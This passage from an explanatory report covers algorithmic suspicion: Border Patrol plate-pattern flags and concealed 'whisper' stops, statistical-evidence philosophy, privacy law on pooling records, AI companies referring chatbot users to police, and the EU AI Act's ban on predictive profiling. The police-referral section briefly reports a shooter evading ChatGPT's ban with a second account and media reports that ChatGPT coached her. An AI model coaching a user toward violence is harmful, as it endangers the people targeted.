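Judges have grounds to resist treating a flag as suspicion. In the 2020 case, the majority said that police must suspect a particular person of a particular crime and that a demographic profile alone would not be enough. Flagging a route as "abnormal" does not identify a crime. The Court has also refused to let police stop and frisk someone on an anonymous tip with no sign that the informant was reliable. A judge could likewise ask how often the software's flags have been right.

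Such resistance is less likely near the border, where courts have long deferred to the government. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, a law review article on predictive policing there, argues for statutory safeguards over a stricter standard of suspicion or a ban, because judges are unlikely to abandon their deference and a ban would also stop the development of tools that might reduce discrimination.

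### How the Border Patrol chooses drivers

The US Border Patrol already uses flags to choose drivers for police to stop. Tau and Burke (2025) uncovered the programme for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, by interviewing eight former officials and reviewing thousands of pages of records.

Cameras photograph the number plates of passing vehicles, and software records each plate's text and location. An algorithm then looks for unusual movements, based on where a vehicle came from, where it went and which route it took. Agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. A person inspects the patterns the algorithm flags, but Tau and Burke could not establish what counts as a quick turnaround or an odd route. The agency hides some cameras in traffic barrels, and placed one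 in the Phoenix area, more than 120 miles from Mexico. It has also used plate readers run by other agencies and private companies. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states from one company, Flock Safety.

If agents want to stop a flagged driver, they can send a tip to local police, who find another reason for the stop. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone, after the Border Patrol said his truck might contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo was taking parcels from South Carolina to the border for families in Mexico. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually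 gave up trying to seize the cash and the truck, but the employer estimates the case cost $20,000 in legal fees.

The Supreme Court made this method possible in 1996, when it ruled that a stop for a real traffic offence is lawful whatever the officer's motive. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Police therefore don't have to mention a flag, let alone show that it amounts to reasonable suspicion. They need suspicion only if they prolong the stop beyond its traffic purpose or search without consent, and by then the driver's answers may have given them other grounds for suspicion.

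Babb had stopped Alek Schott in March 2022 for allegedly drifting out of his lane. Border Patrol agents had noticed that Schott drove from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and drove back. He had gone there for a business meeting. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), Schott refused a search, so Babb called for a sniffer dog. Video shows the handler gesturing upwards just before the dog jumped at the truck. Officers recorded the jump as an alert, searched for 40 minutes and found nothing.

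On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic offence and that a county policy or custom had caused the stop. Schott's dashcam showed that he had stayed in his lane. If he had drifted, the initial stop would probably have been lawful, with or without the Border Patrol's tip. These grounds are narrower than the defeat for mass surveillance of drivers described in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), a statement from Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice.

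In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the Border Patrol also uses financial data. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) reports that Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams do this work, and identifies one in Washington State and one in Texas. Kyle Olson, who works on a licensed cannabis farm in California, was driving home to Wisconsin with cannabis products in May when a Montana highway patrol sergeant stopped him. The sergeant told him that his number plate was partly obstructed. Olson later learned from a document he received during his prosecution that a Border Patrol agent, Matthew Phelps, had reported seeing "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Phelps had also checked Olson's criminal history before alerting the sergeant, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government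 Is Using Your Financial Data*.

Police charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. The tip led them to drugs, but one success is little evidence of how often such tips are right. It is also unclear how much an algorithm contributed. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) describes bank records going into a computer in bulk, but the passages it quotes from the document describe an agent reviewing databases.

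Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution. It said the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the United States, and that it could not give details for national security reasons. In 2026 a spokesperson called the financial work "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. The agency would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors, whether it gets warrants for the data or how many of its 20 sectors have such teams.

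Without those details, nobody outside the agency can judge how well the flags work. One former agent told the Associated Press that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector did not know of any successful stop based on plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing. The agency could resolve the question by publishing how many vehicles it flagged, how many of those police searched and how many contained contraband. Because smugglers are a tiny share of drivers, even a good algorithm could flag mostly innocent people.

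### A driver who found out

Few drivers ever learn that an algorithm has flagged them. Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, describes one who did. In September 2025, Grace Knowles was on a long road trip, driving from New Orleans towards Florida, when an officer stopped her and said she had been in the left lane too long. He asked for proof of where she had been, and she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then told her that he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns".

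The officer invited Knowles into his car and showed her a map of the places where cameras had recorded her. He had thought she was lying about New Orleans because a gap in camera coverage left him with no record of her car there. Without the pamphlet, she might have found it hard to persuade him otherwise.

This is one person's account, and Stanley says only that the Border Patrol may have been involved. But it resembles the stops in Texas, and Stanley lists others, including the stop of a man police targeted for driving back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan, where marijuana is legal. Stanley (2025) had already warned that Flock was offering to analyse driving patterns for police. Stanley mainly objects that officers used to look up the movements of a car they already suspected, whereas the software now searches everyone's movements for suspects. In *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious'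 drivers who haven't broken law*, Greenwood (2026) points out that plate readers also have accepted uses, such as finding stolen cars. A match with a list of stolen cars relates to a specific crime that has already happened, and an officer can check it by reading the plate.

Courts may also object to how police obtained the data. A federal judge has held that a warrantless search of Flock's records violated a driver's Fourth Amendment rights, as Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports. If other judges agree, defendants could challenge a flag without showing that it was unreliable.

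### Synthetic suspicion

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, calls it "synthetic suspicion" when AI creates the justification for police action (*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, 2026). The danger is that software will replace evidence, investigation and human review, while police conceal its role from courts and defendants.

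Laperruque's examples include the Border Patrol's two programmes and ELITE, a tool Palantir made for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ELITE maps possible deportation targets and gives a confidence score for each address. An ICE officer testified that a raid was based on an ELITE lead and that he did not know what data the tool's recommendations were based on. Laperruque also cites wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition matches. In at least three cases reported in the past year, the person arrested spent months in jail. The senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee has said that ICE officials told him an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the agency's face recognition app identifies someone as an alien.

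ICE's tools fit the definition better than the Border Patrol's programmes do. An officer who trusts an app over a birth certificate has let software overrule evidence, and an officer who can't say what a score is based on has not reviewed the score. In the Border Patrol's programmes, a person inspects the flagged routes, and Phelps seems to have examined Olson's finances himself. Much of what is wrong with the Border Patrol stops would remain if agents did all the analysis by hand, because police would still be hiding the real reason for the stop.

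The term also covers mistakes that need different remedies. A face recognition match links a particular person to a known crime, so police can check it against an alibi or a phone record before they arrest anyone. A travel flag isn't tied to a known crime, so the driver can only explain the journey, and the officer has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

### Do these stops violate the presumption of innocence?

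Critics often say that such stops treat innocent people as guilty. Their argument needs three premises:

1. The state must treat people as innocent unless it has evidence that they themselves have done wrong.
2. To stop and question a driver about crime is to stop treating that driver as innocent.
3. A flag for an unusual route is not evidence that the driver has done wrong, only that the journey resembles those of some criminals.

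If all three are true, police wrong a driver like Knowles even when they are polite and let her go.

Many lawyers reject the opening premise because the presumption of innocence is a rule for trials. It requires the prosecution to prove its case, and the US Supreme Court said in 1979 that it does not determine the rights of people in jail awaiting trial. Police could hardly investigate anyone if they had to believe everyone was innocent. European judges have sometimes taken a broader view. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on privacy grounds that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA of people it had not convicted, but it also noted that these people were being treated like convicts although they were entitled to be presumed innocent. Critics can avoid most of the legal objection by arguing only that the state should not impose a serious burden on people without evidence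 about their own conduct. This is a principle of fairness rather than a rule of criminal procedure, and it is close to what reasonable suspicion already requires.

The strength of the critics' case about what a stop does to the driver depends on what officers do after the stop. Defenders can reply that questioning is not an accusation, since police also question witnesses and most innocent drivers are soon on their way. That reply is a fair defence of a two-minute conversation, but not of the hour that Schott spent at the roadside or of Gutierrez Lugo's arrest.

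The most difficult objection is that a driver's route is part of the driver's own conduct, and that officers' hunches are statistical too. A detective who finds a car suspicious is comparing it with cars remembered from earlier cases, but cannot list the features or give an error rate. A former Border Patrol official described the plate system as a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done. If hunches are acceptable, it seems odd to forbid a comparison that someone could test.

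New York's record shows how unreliable police hunches can be. Officers there made about 4.4 million street stops between 2004 and mid-2012, and 88% led to neither an arrest nor a summons. In 2013 a federal court ruled the city's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) trained a statistical model on stops for suspected weapon possession. By the model's estimate, the person had less than a 1% chance of carrying a weapon in more than 40% of these stops. They calculated that police could have found most of the weapons, with smaller racial disparities, by making only the 6% of stops that the model rated most likely to turn one up.

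This is strong evidence that a tested model can be better than an officer's instinct. But the comparison covers only people whom officers had already chosen to stop, and it depends on records that researchers could examine. The Border Patrol has kept its flags out of court papers and has proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details about its plate readers. A secret model is no easier to inspect than a hunch, and may be harder, because a defence lawyer can question an officer. Researchers are also finding better ways to examine human judgement. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to study stops and consent searches in New York officers' body camera footage.

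The objection therefore supports only models that police disclose and test. It also leaves open whether resemblance to past criminals, however accurately measured, is evidence against a particular person.

### The gatecrasher problem

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen posed that question in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) with the example of a rodeo where only 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid. The organisers, who issued no tickets and have no witnesses, choose one spectator and sue for the price of admission. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1% chance that this spectator is a gatecrasher, so the organisers should apparently win. By the same reasoning, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

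Most people think the court should not hold the spectator liable. If only 50 people had paid, there would be a 95% chance that any given spectator hadn't, but it would still seem unfair to pick one and demand money based on a headcount.

Judith Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), explained the difference by saying that individual evidence has an appropriate causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove. A steward who testifies to seeing the spectator climb the fence says so because the spectator climbed it. The headcount would support the same claim against anyone in the seats. But it is hard to say which causal connections are appropriate, since a spectator who climbed the fence also added one to the headcount.

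Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, proposed a different test. They ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the person had been innocent. If the spectator had paid, an honest steward would not have reported a climb, so the testimony is sensitive to the truth. The headcount is not. If 51 people had paid instead of 50, the chance for any one spectator would still be 94.9%. (Cohen's own figures are an awkward case, because a 500th payer would bring the chance down to exactly 50% and defeat the claim.)

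Enoch and colleagues also explain that courts should care about this because punishment can discourage an offence only if people can avoid punishment by not committing the offence. If judges held people liable based on headcounts, a spectator surrounded by gatecrashers would have almost no reason to pay, because paying would not prevent a lawsuit.

American law on suspicion does not follow either account consistently. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that police with a warrant to search a bar could not search every customer just for being there. In 2003 it allowed police who found cocaine in a car to arrest all three men inside when none of them would say whose it was, even though two of them might have been innocent.

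The rodeo example is also about liability, whereas police stop people to find out more. Few spectators would object if a steward asked everyone for a receipt, even though many had paid. They would have better reason to object if the steward detained one person for an hour because most people in that row had not paid. Statistical evidence can justify a small burden that leads to better evidence, but it gives much weaker support to a burden that works like a penalty.

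### A 95% mule score

Suppose a bank's model gives two accounts a score of 95%, and the score is accurate, so 95 of every 100 such accounts are mule accounts. The first account received money from four accounts that fraud victims had reported, and sent it abroad within minutes. The second belongs to a 19-year-old who recently arrived from another country and lives in an area where the bank has found many money mules. A real model probably wouldn't reach 95% on the second set of facts, but the example gives both accounts the same score so that only the reasons for it differ.

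On Thomson's view, the bank has individual evidence about the first account. The payments are in the records because somebody used the account to move the money. The second holder's age and address have no such connection with a crime, so the score is like the headcount at the rodeo.

The sensitivity test gives the same result, and a bank could run it as a calculation by replacing the account's transactions with those of an ordinary customer, leaving everything else unchanged and running the model again. Account R, the suspected mule account in the earlier example, scored 97%. Without the many payers, the fast transfers and the links to reported accounts, only its newness would count against it, and its score would fall to 1.8%. The 19-year-old's score would stay at 95%. That customer would also be under suspicion whether or not they ever helped a criminal, which is the incentive problem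 Enoch and colleagues describe.

Even the first score does not show whether the holder knew the money was stolen, because the payments would look the same if a fake job offer had deceived them. The score would therefore be a poor basis for prosecuting the holder or for imposing restrictions of up to three years under Singapore's new law.

A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, could reply that these distinctions don't reduce mistakes, since freezing 100 accounts of either kind will freeze five innocent ones. That is correct, and it is the main reason philosophers still disagree about statistical evidence. But an innocent customer in the first group can explain a payment, produce an invoice or show that someone else had taken over the account, while one in the second group can't do anything about being 19 and new to the country. The first score is probably enough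 for a short hold on a suspicious transfer. The second would justify at most a closer look at the account's transactions, which might provide the individual evidence that the score lacks.

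## Privacy and the pooling of bank, telecom and online data

A bank can examine one suspicious account using records it already holds. But to decide which accounts are suspicious, it has to process every customer's records, because a detection tool learns what is unusual from what ordinary customers do.

Suppose 60% of known mule accounts send money on within an hour of receiving it. The bank can't judge how suspicious this is until it knows how often other customers do the same. If 30% of them do, perhaps because their rent goes out on payday, the pattern only doubles the odds that an account is a mule account. If 0.2% do, it multiplies the odds by 300.

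The bank could estimate that figure from a random sample of customers, with their names removed. But to find unreported mules, the tool has to score every account, and nearly all the people whose payments it processes are innocent. A more accurate tool would wrongly flag fewer of them, but it would still process all their payments.

### Collection, combination and inference

These tools can intrude on privacy through collection (obtaining and keeping records about someone), combination (joining records about the same person from different sources), and inference (using records to conclude something that none of them states).

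Suppose Daniel buys a coffee every Tuesday evening at a café next to a church hall. His bank has a record of each purchase. His phone company's records place his phone near the hall from 7 pm until 8.30 pm. The church's website lists an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting there at that time. None of these records is sensitive by itself, and one is public. Someone who combined them would probably infer that Daniel is a recovering alcoholic, which he may not have told his employer. That inference could also be wrong, because he might be the hall's caretaker.

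Daniel needs a rule about who may combine the records held by the bank, the phone company and the church, and what they may do with the result. A rule against unnecessary collection would not protect him, since all three have good reasons to keep their records. American constitutional law mostly governs how the government obtains records, while European courts have paid more attention to what it does with them afterwards.

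### Bank records and phone locations in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. But they do not need one to obtain information in which a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had not conducted a search when they used subpoenas, not a warrant, to get a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from two banks. It reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to his banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. In 1979 the Court applied this reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a robbery suspect had dialled. Congress softened the doctrine's effect on bank records with a 1978 law that requires federal agencies to follow a legal procedure, and usually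 to notify the customer, before they obtain the records. The law has many exceptions and does not cover state police.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies of electronics shops had used court orders, which required less evidence than a warrant, to obtain records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. A phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, so its location reveals far more than a cheque does. People also do not really choose to share their location with a phone company, because they can hardly live without a phone today.

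In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to two hours of location data. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but the robber had appeared to be talking on a phone, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave police an hour of anonymous locations for 19 users. It then provided two hours of movements for nine of them, including places outside the circle, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

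Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. Writing for five of them, Justice Elena Kagan noted that Google's records placed a phone within about 20 metres and logged it roughly 720 times a day, compared with 101 times in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Kagan replied that a single visit to a psychiatrist can be private, and that a time limit does little to restrain officers who can pick any two hours from a complete record. The government also argued that users had chosen to turn the feature on, but almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to turn something on. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

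Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further and held that the later stages of the search were unconstitutional. She pointed out that officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and "narrowed the list only because Google insisted on it". The data for three of the nine users they settled on showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. A geofence search starts with a crime and looks through many people's records for someone who fits, much as a fraud tool does, so police inevitably learn about bystanders.

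Google can no longer answer such warrants because, since July 2025, it has stored this location history on users' own devices. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps still collect locations, and that it is unclear how the ruling affects demands for the names of everyone who searched for particular words. Fallon, a lawyer, writes that Pennsylvania's highest court had already held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches.

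*Miller* still applies to bank records, and Kagan repeated the Court's view in *Carpenter* that they reveal much less than a location history. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, asked why people have "truly shared" their bank records but not the location data they gave Google. In 1976 a bank held cheques and deposit slips, but card payments now show where a customer eats, travels and sees a doctor. Daniel's coffee purchases place him next to the church hall almost as reliably as his phone does. Police would normally need a warrant for the phone data, but the Constitution would not require one for the purchases. Legal limits on the Border Patrol's use of financial data therefore come mainly from statutes.

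### European limits on analysing data

European Union law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to police units, which compare it with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. A Belgian human rights group challenged its country's version of these rules, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the EU's Court of Justice upheld the system but restricted it heavily. Authorities may use it only against terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel. The rules had allowed them to keep every passenger's data for five years, but they now need objective evidence that a passenger may be connected with such a crime to keep that passenger's data beyond six months.

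In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the people flagged by the automated checks found that at least five out of six were false positives. Influenced by this error rate, the Court required a person to review every match before the authorities act against a passenger.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights they give them, without human intervention, because the EU rules require criteria to be set in advance. The judges added that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the decision in court. Police could probably still use machine learning to find patterns in old cases if they then fixed and reviewed the criteria before applying them to passengers.

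Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled more directly on combining data in February 2023. Under a state law, police in Hesse used Palantir software to search several police databases at once, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The court held that both laws violated the right to control information about oneself. It reasoned that analysing lawfully collected records together can produce new knowledge about a person, so the analysis needs its own justification. The laws let police carry out this analysis to prevent crime without requiring a sufficiently specific danger, and placed few limits on the data or methods.

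The German court required police to have stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis, but it did not ban such software. To run open-ended analysis on large amounts of data, including data about victims and witnesses, police need signs of a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. The threshold can be lower if a law allows only limited data and simple searches. Self-learning systems need special safeguards because people may lose track of how these systems reach their results.

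Hesse rewrote its law that year, but other states have since had disputes over Palantir. Bavaria began using Palantir's software in 2024. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group, filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that the police could analyse data about people who had only reported or witnessed a crime. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir before state law allowed them to use its software. Police forces value the software's speed, since officers otherwise have to search each database separately. Critics also object to relying on an American company for such sensitive work, but this is a separate problem, since software written in Germany could combine the same records.

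The Dutch dispute over SyRI, a system for finding welfare and tax fraud, was about secrecy. SyRI could link 17 categories of government data, including work, benefits, debts and housing, and compare the linked data with a risk model. If the model flagged someone for investigation, officials could keep a risk report on that person for up to two years without telling them. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

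The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to process personal data, and that new technology could help. But the government would not disclose the model or its risk indicators because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the model discriminated. Discrimination was a real risk because officials had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

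### The case for pooling, and its legal basis

Scammers benefit when each company sees only part of a fraud. The Home Office gives the example of criminals who persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, and so received the one-time passcodes sent by the victim's bank. The bank saw a correct code and the phone company saw a new SIM, neither of which is unusual. But a new SIM followed an hour later by a large payment is a strong warning sign.

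There is a strong argument for sharing information because many scams start long before the bank could notice anything. In 2023, 53% of reported cases in which criminals tricked someone into sending money involved social media, messaging or call platforms. The Home Office says nobody has a complete and current picture of the threat because of a "fragmented data landscape".

Companies can often answer a specific question about a customer without sharing a whole database. To stop SIM fraud, a bank only needs to ask the phone company whether a customer's SIM has changed in the past day, and doesn't need the customer's call records or location. A list of phone numbers that several victims have reported is also fairly unobjectionable, because each number is on it for a specific reason. The most intrusive option is a pool of ordinary customers' records that analysts can search for new patterns.

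It is not yet clear where Britain's Online Crime Centre falls on this range. Some of its data will concern misused websites, emails and phone numbers. The rest will concern criminals' behaviour, and the effect of that data on privacy depends on how analysts decide who is a criminal. The centre's partners include GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the public should know whether agencies can use the shared data for purposes other than fighting fraud.

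British law already allows much of this sharing. Since 2013, anyone has been able to give the National Crime Agency information for its work without breaching a duty of confidence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognises crime prevention as a legitimate reason for companies to use personal data, so they no longer have to weigh that use against the individual's interests each time, though it must still be necessary. These rules cover whether a bank may hand over data, but they do not set a level of suspicion that police must reach before combining it with phone or social media records.

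The German court would require such a threshold. Under its test, police could fairly easily justify combining reported accounts and phone numbers, but ordinary fraud probably would not justify open-ended analysis of everyone's records. Neither the German nor the EU ruling binds courts in Britain, which is outside the EU. But Britain is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so a secret risk model there could face the same objection as SyRI.

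EU countries have also found it hard to pool data between banks. Five Dutch banks set up a joint company in 2020 to monitor their customers' payments. They began to wind down the joint monitoring in 2024 because new EU anti-money-laundering rules would largely limit such sharing to higher-risk customers. The limit protects most customers' privacy but makes it harder to discover a network whose members all look ordinary to their own banks.

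Singapore gives police a broader power. Under a law that parliament passed in September 2026, they can order companies to share details of a suspicious account and search for linked accounts. This law is the main legal basis for pooling, because Singapore's constitution contains no express right to privacy and its main data protection law does not apply to public agencies.

Under the European tests, that law raises the greatest concern when searches extend beyond the accounts victims have reported. Police have a specific reason to share the details of a reported account. After two or three rounds of searching for linked accounts, however, the only evidence against a customer may be an indirect link to a reported one. The German court's sliding scale suggests that police should need more evidence to extend the search, or should look at less data about each person. Police set the search conditions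 in advance, as the EU court requires, but a company that disabled every matching account before anyone reviewed the matches would fall short of that court's rule on human review.

Singapore could also face the Dutch government's problem with secrecy, because scammers would exploit the conditions if they were published. Letting an outside auditor see the conditions would reduce the problem without helping scammers. American constitutional law would restrict this kind of pooling least, because the third-party doctrine covers bank records and dialled numbers. Constitutional protection would apply mainly to location data.

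### AI companies that report users to the police

AI companies also hold revealing records of what people tell chatbots. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company monitors ChatGPT users. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. The company can ban the user, and it notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

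This policy became controversial after a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence, but had not told the police. The company told 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered referring her to the police but decided that her activity did not meet its threshold. She later opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

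OpenAI then promised Canada a direct point of contact for the police. It also said it had already changed its rules in ways that would have led it to report the shooter (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). Under the policy it published in April, staff can refer a user who has not named a target, a method or a time.

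Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to America's clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, whereas referrals about planned violence are mostly voluntary.

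Other AI companies also report users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two referrals by the company in six weeks and criticizes it for not publishing a threshold for either referral.

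British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants the law to set a clear threshold, which he told paNOW would protect the public and also protect companies from privacy complaints. In September, the province's attorney general asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant a new law or the digital safety bill that the government had introduced in June (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

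The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that the bill's transparency duty would make companies publish their safety policies and statistics, but not report particular incidents. A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. The bill still appeared to be pending on 2 December, when *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) reported the federal privacy commissioner's views on it.

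The best argument for referrals is that a company may be the only one to know about a planned attack. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida financial analyst who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty. His own words about a particular woman are evidence much more specific to an individual than a flag for an unusual route. There is also a precedent in medicine, as California's courts have required therapists since 1976 to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

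But a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer at an AI company sees only text and may mistake fiction or an angry outburst for a plan. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed on messages about killing his son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and is now under electronic monitoring. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or was helping him write a story. A company that reports a user should send the whole exchange.

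Referrals may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including some who would have accepted advice to get help. Large fines could make this worse. According to an article on Bill C-34 in The Epoch Times, unclear duties and heavy penalties would push companies to over-comply. A company that faces a fine for missing an attacker but no penalty for reporting an innocent user will tend to report too many people. A narrow duty to report specific, credible threats would create less pressure to over-report than a general duty to prevent harm.

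In the United States, a duty to search for threats could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restricts the government, so a company can normally monitor its own service and report what it finds. If a law forced companies to search every conversation, judges might treat them as agents of the police and require a warrant. American law on child abuse images avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it.

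## Which predictive tools are banned, and the case for a wider ban

Privacy law mostly limits how police obtain and combine records, but the European Union also restricts what software can be used to predict from them. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has prohibited some systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The article leaves most predictive policing lawful, and campaigners in Britain want a much broader ban.

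### What Article 5(1)(d) prohibits

The ban covers systems that assess the risk that a "natural person" (a human being, not a company) will commit a criminal offence, based "solely" on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. It applies to companies that sell a system for this purpose and to anyone who uses one.

The European Commission explained how it interprets the ban in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines. In the Commission's view, the ban does not cover forecasts about places, ratings of companies or predictions of administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. A sole trader still counts as a person. A government can't escape the ban just by calling a crime an administrative offence, because the EU's Court of Justice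 applies its own definition of a crime.

Profiling has the same broad meaning as in EU data protection law and includes automated analysis of someone's behaviour, movements or finances. Nearly every score for a person involves profiling, so most disputes will be about the word "solely". The Commission accepts that other elements can take a tool outside the ban, but only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful". In one of its examples, police act illegally by predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Adding one token fact would not make the prediction lawful.

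The article also exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The word "already" means that police must have the facts before they use the software. For example, if police know that two people have discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups, they may then use number plate records and crime forecasts to investigate a possible robbery. An officer who receives a score and then looks for facts to justify it would not meet this condition.

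The Commission does not apply this order strictly. It also accepts a system that detects dangerous behaviour in a crowd, provided that a person reviews the result, even though the software detects the behaviour first. That example makes sense only if what matters is whether a tool examines what people do or who they are. This test is reasonable but looser than the wording of the exception.

The reason for the ban, given in *Recital 42* of the Act's preamble, is that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour" and not on predictions from traits such as nationality, number of children or level of debt. The recital treats risk analysis that does not profile individuals as outside the ban. One example is software that uses suspicious transactions to estimate the likelihood of fraud "by undertakings", meaning businesses. This passage would protect a model that looks for companies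 laundering money, but it does not clearly protect one that scores a student's current account. A recital can help judges interpret a law but cannot create an exemption by itself.

None of the Act applies to systems used only for national security. A system used for both national security and law enforcement must comply, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines do not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins.

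### Enforcement and amendments

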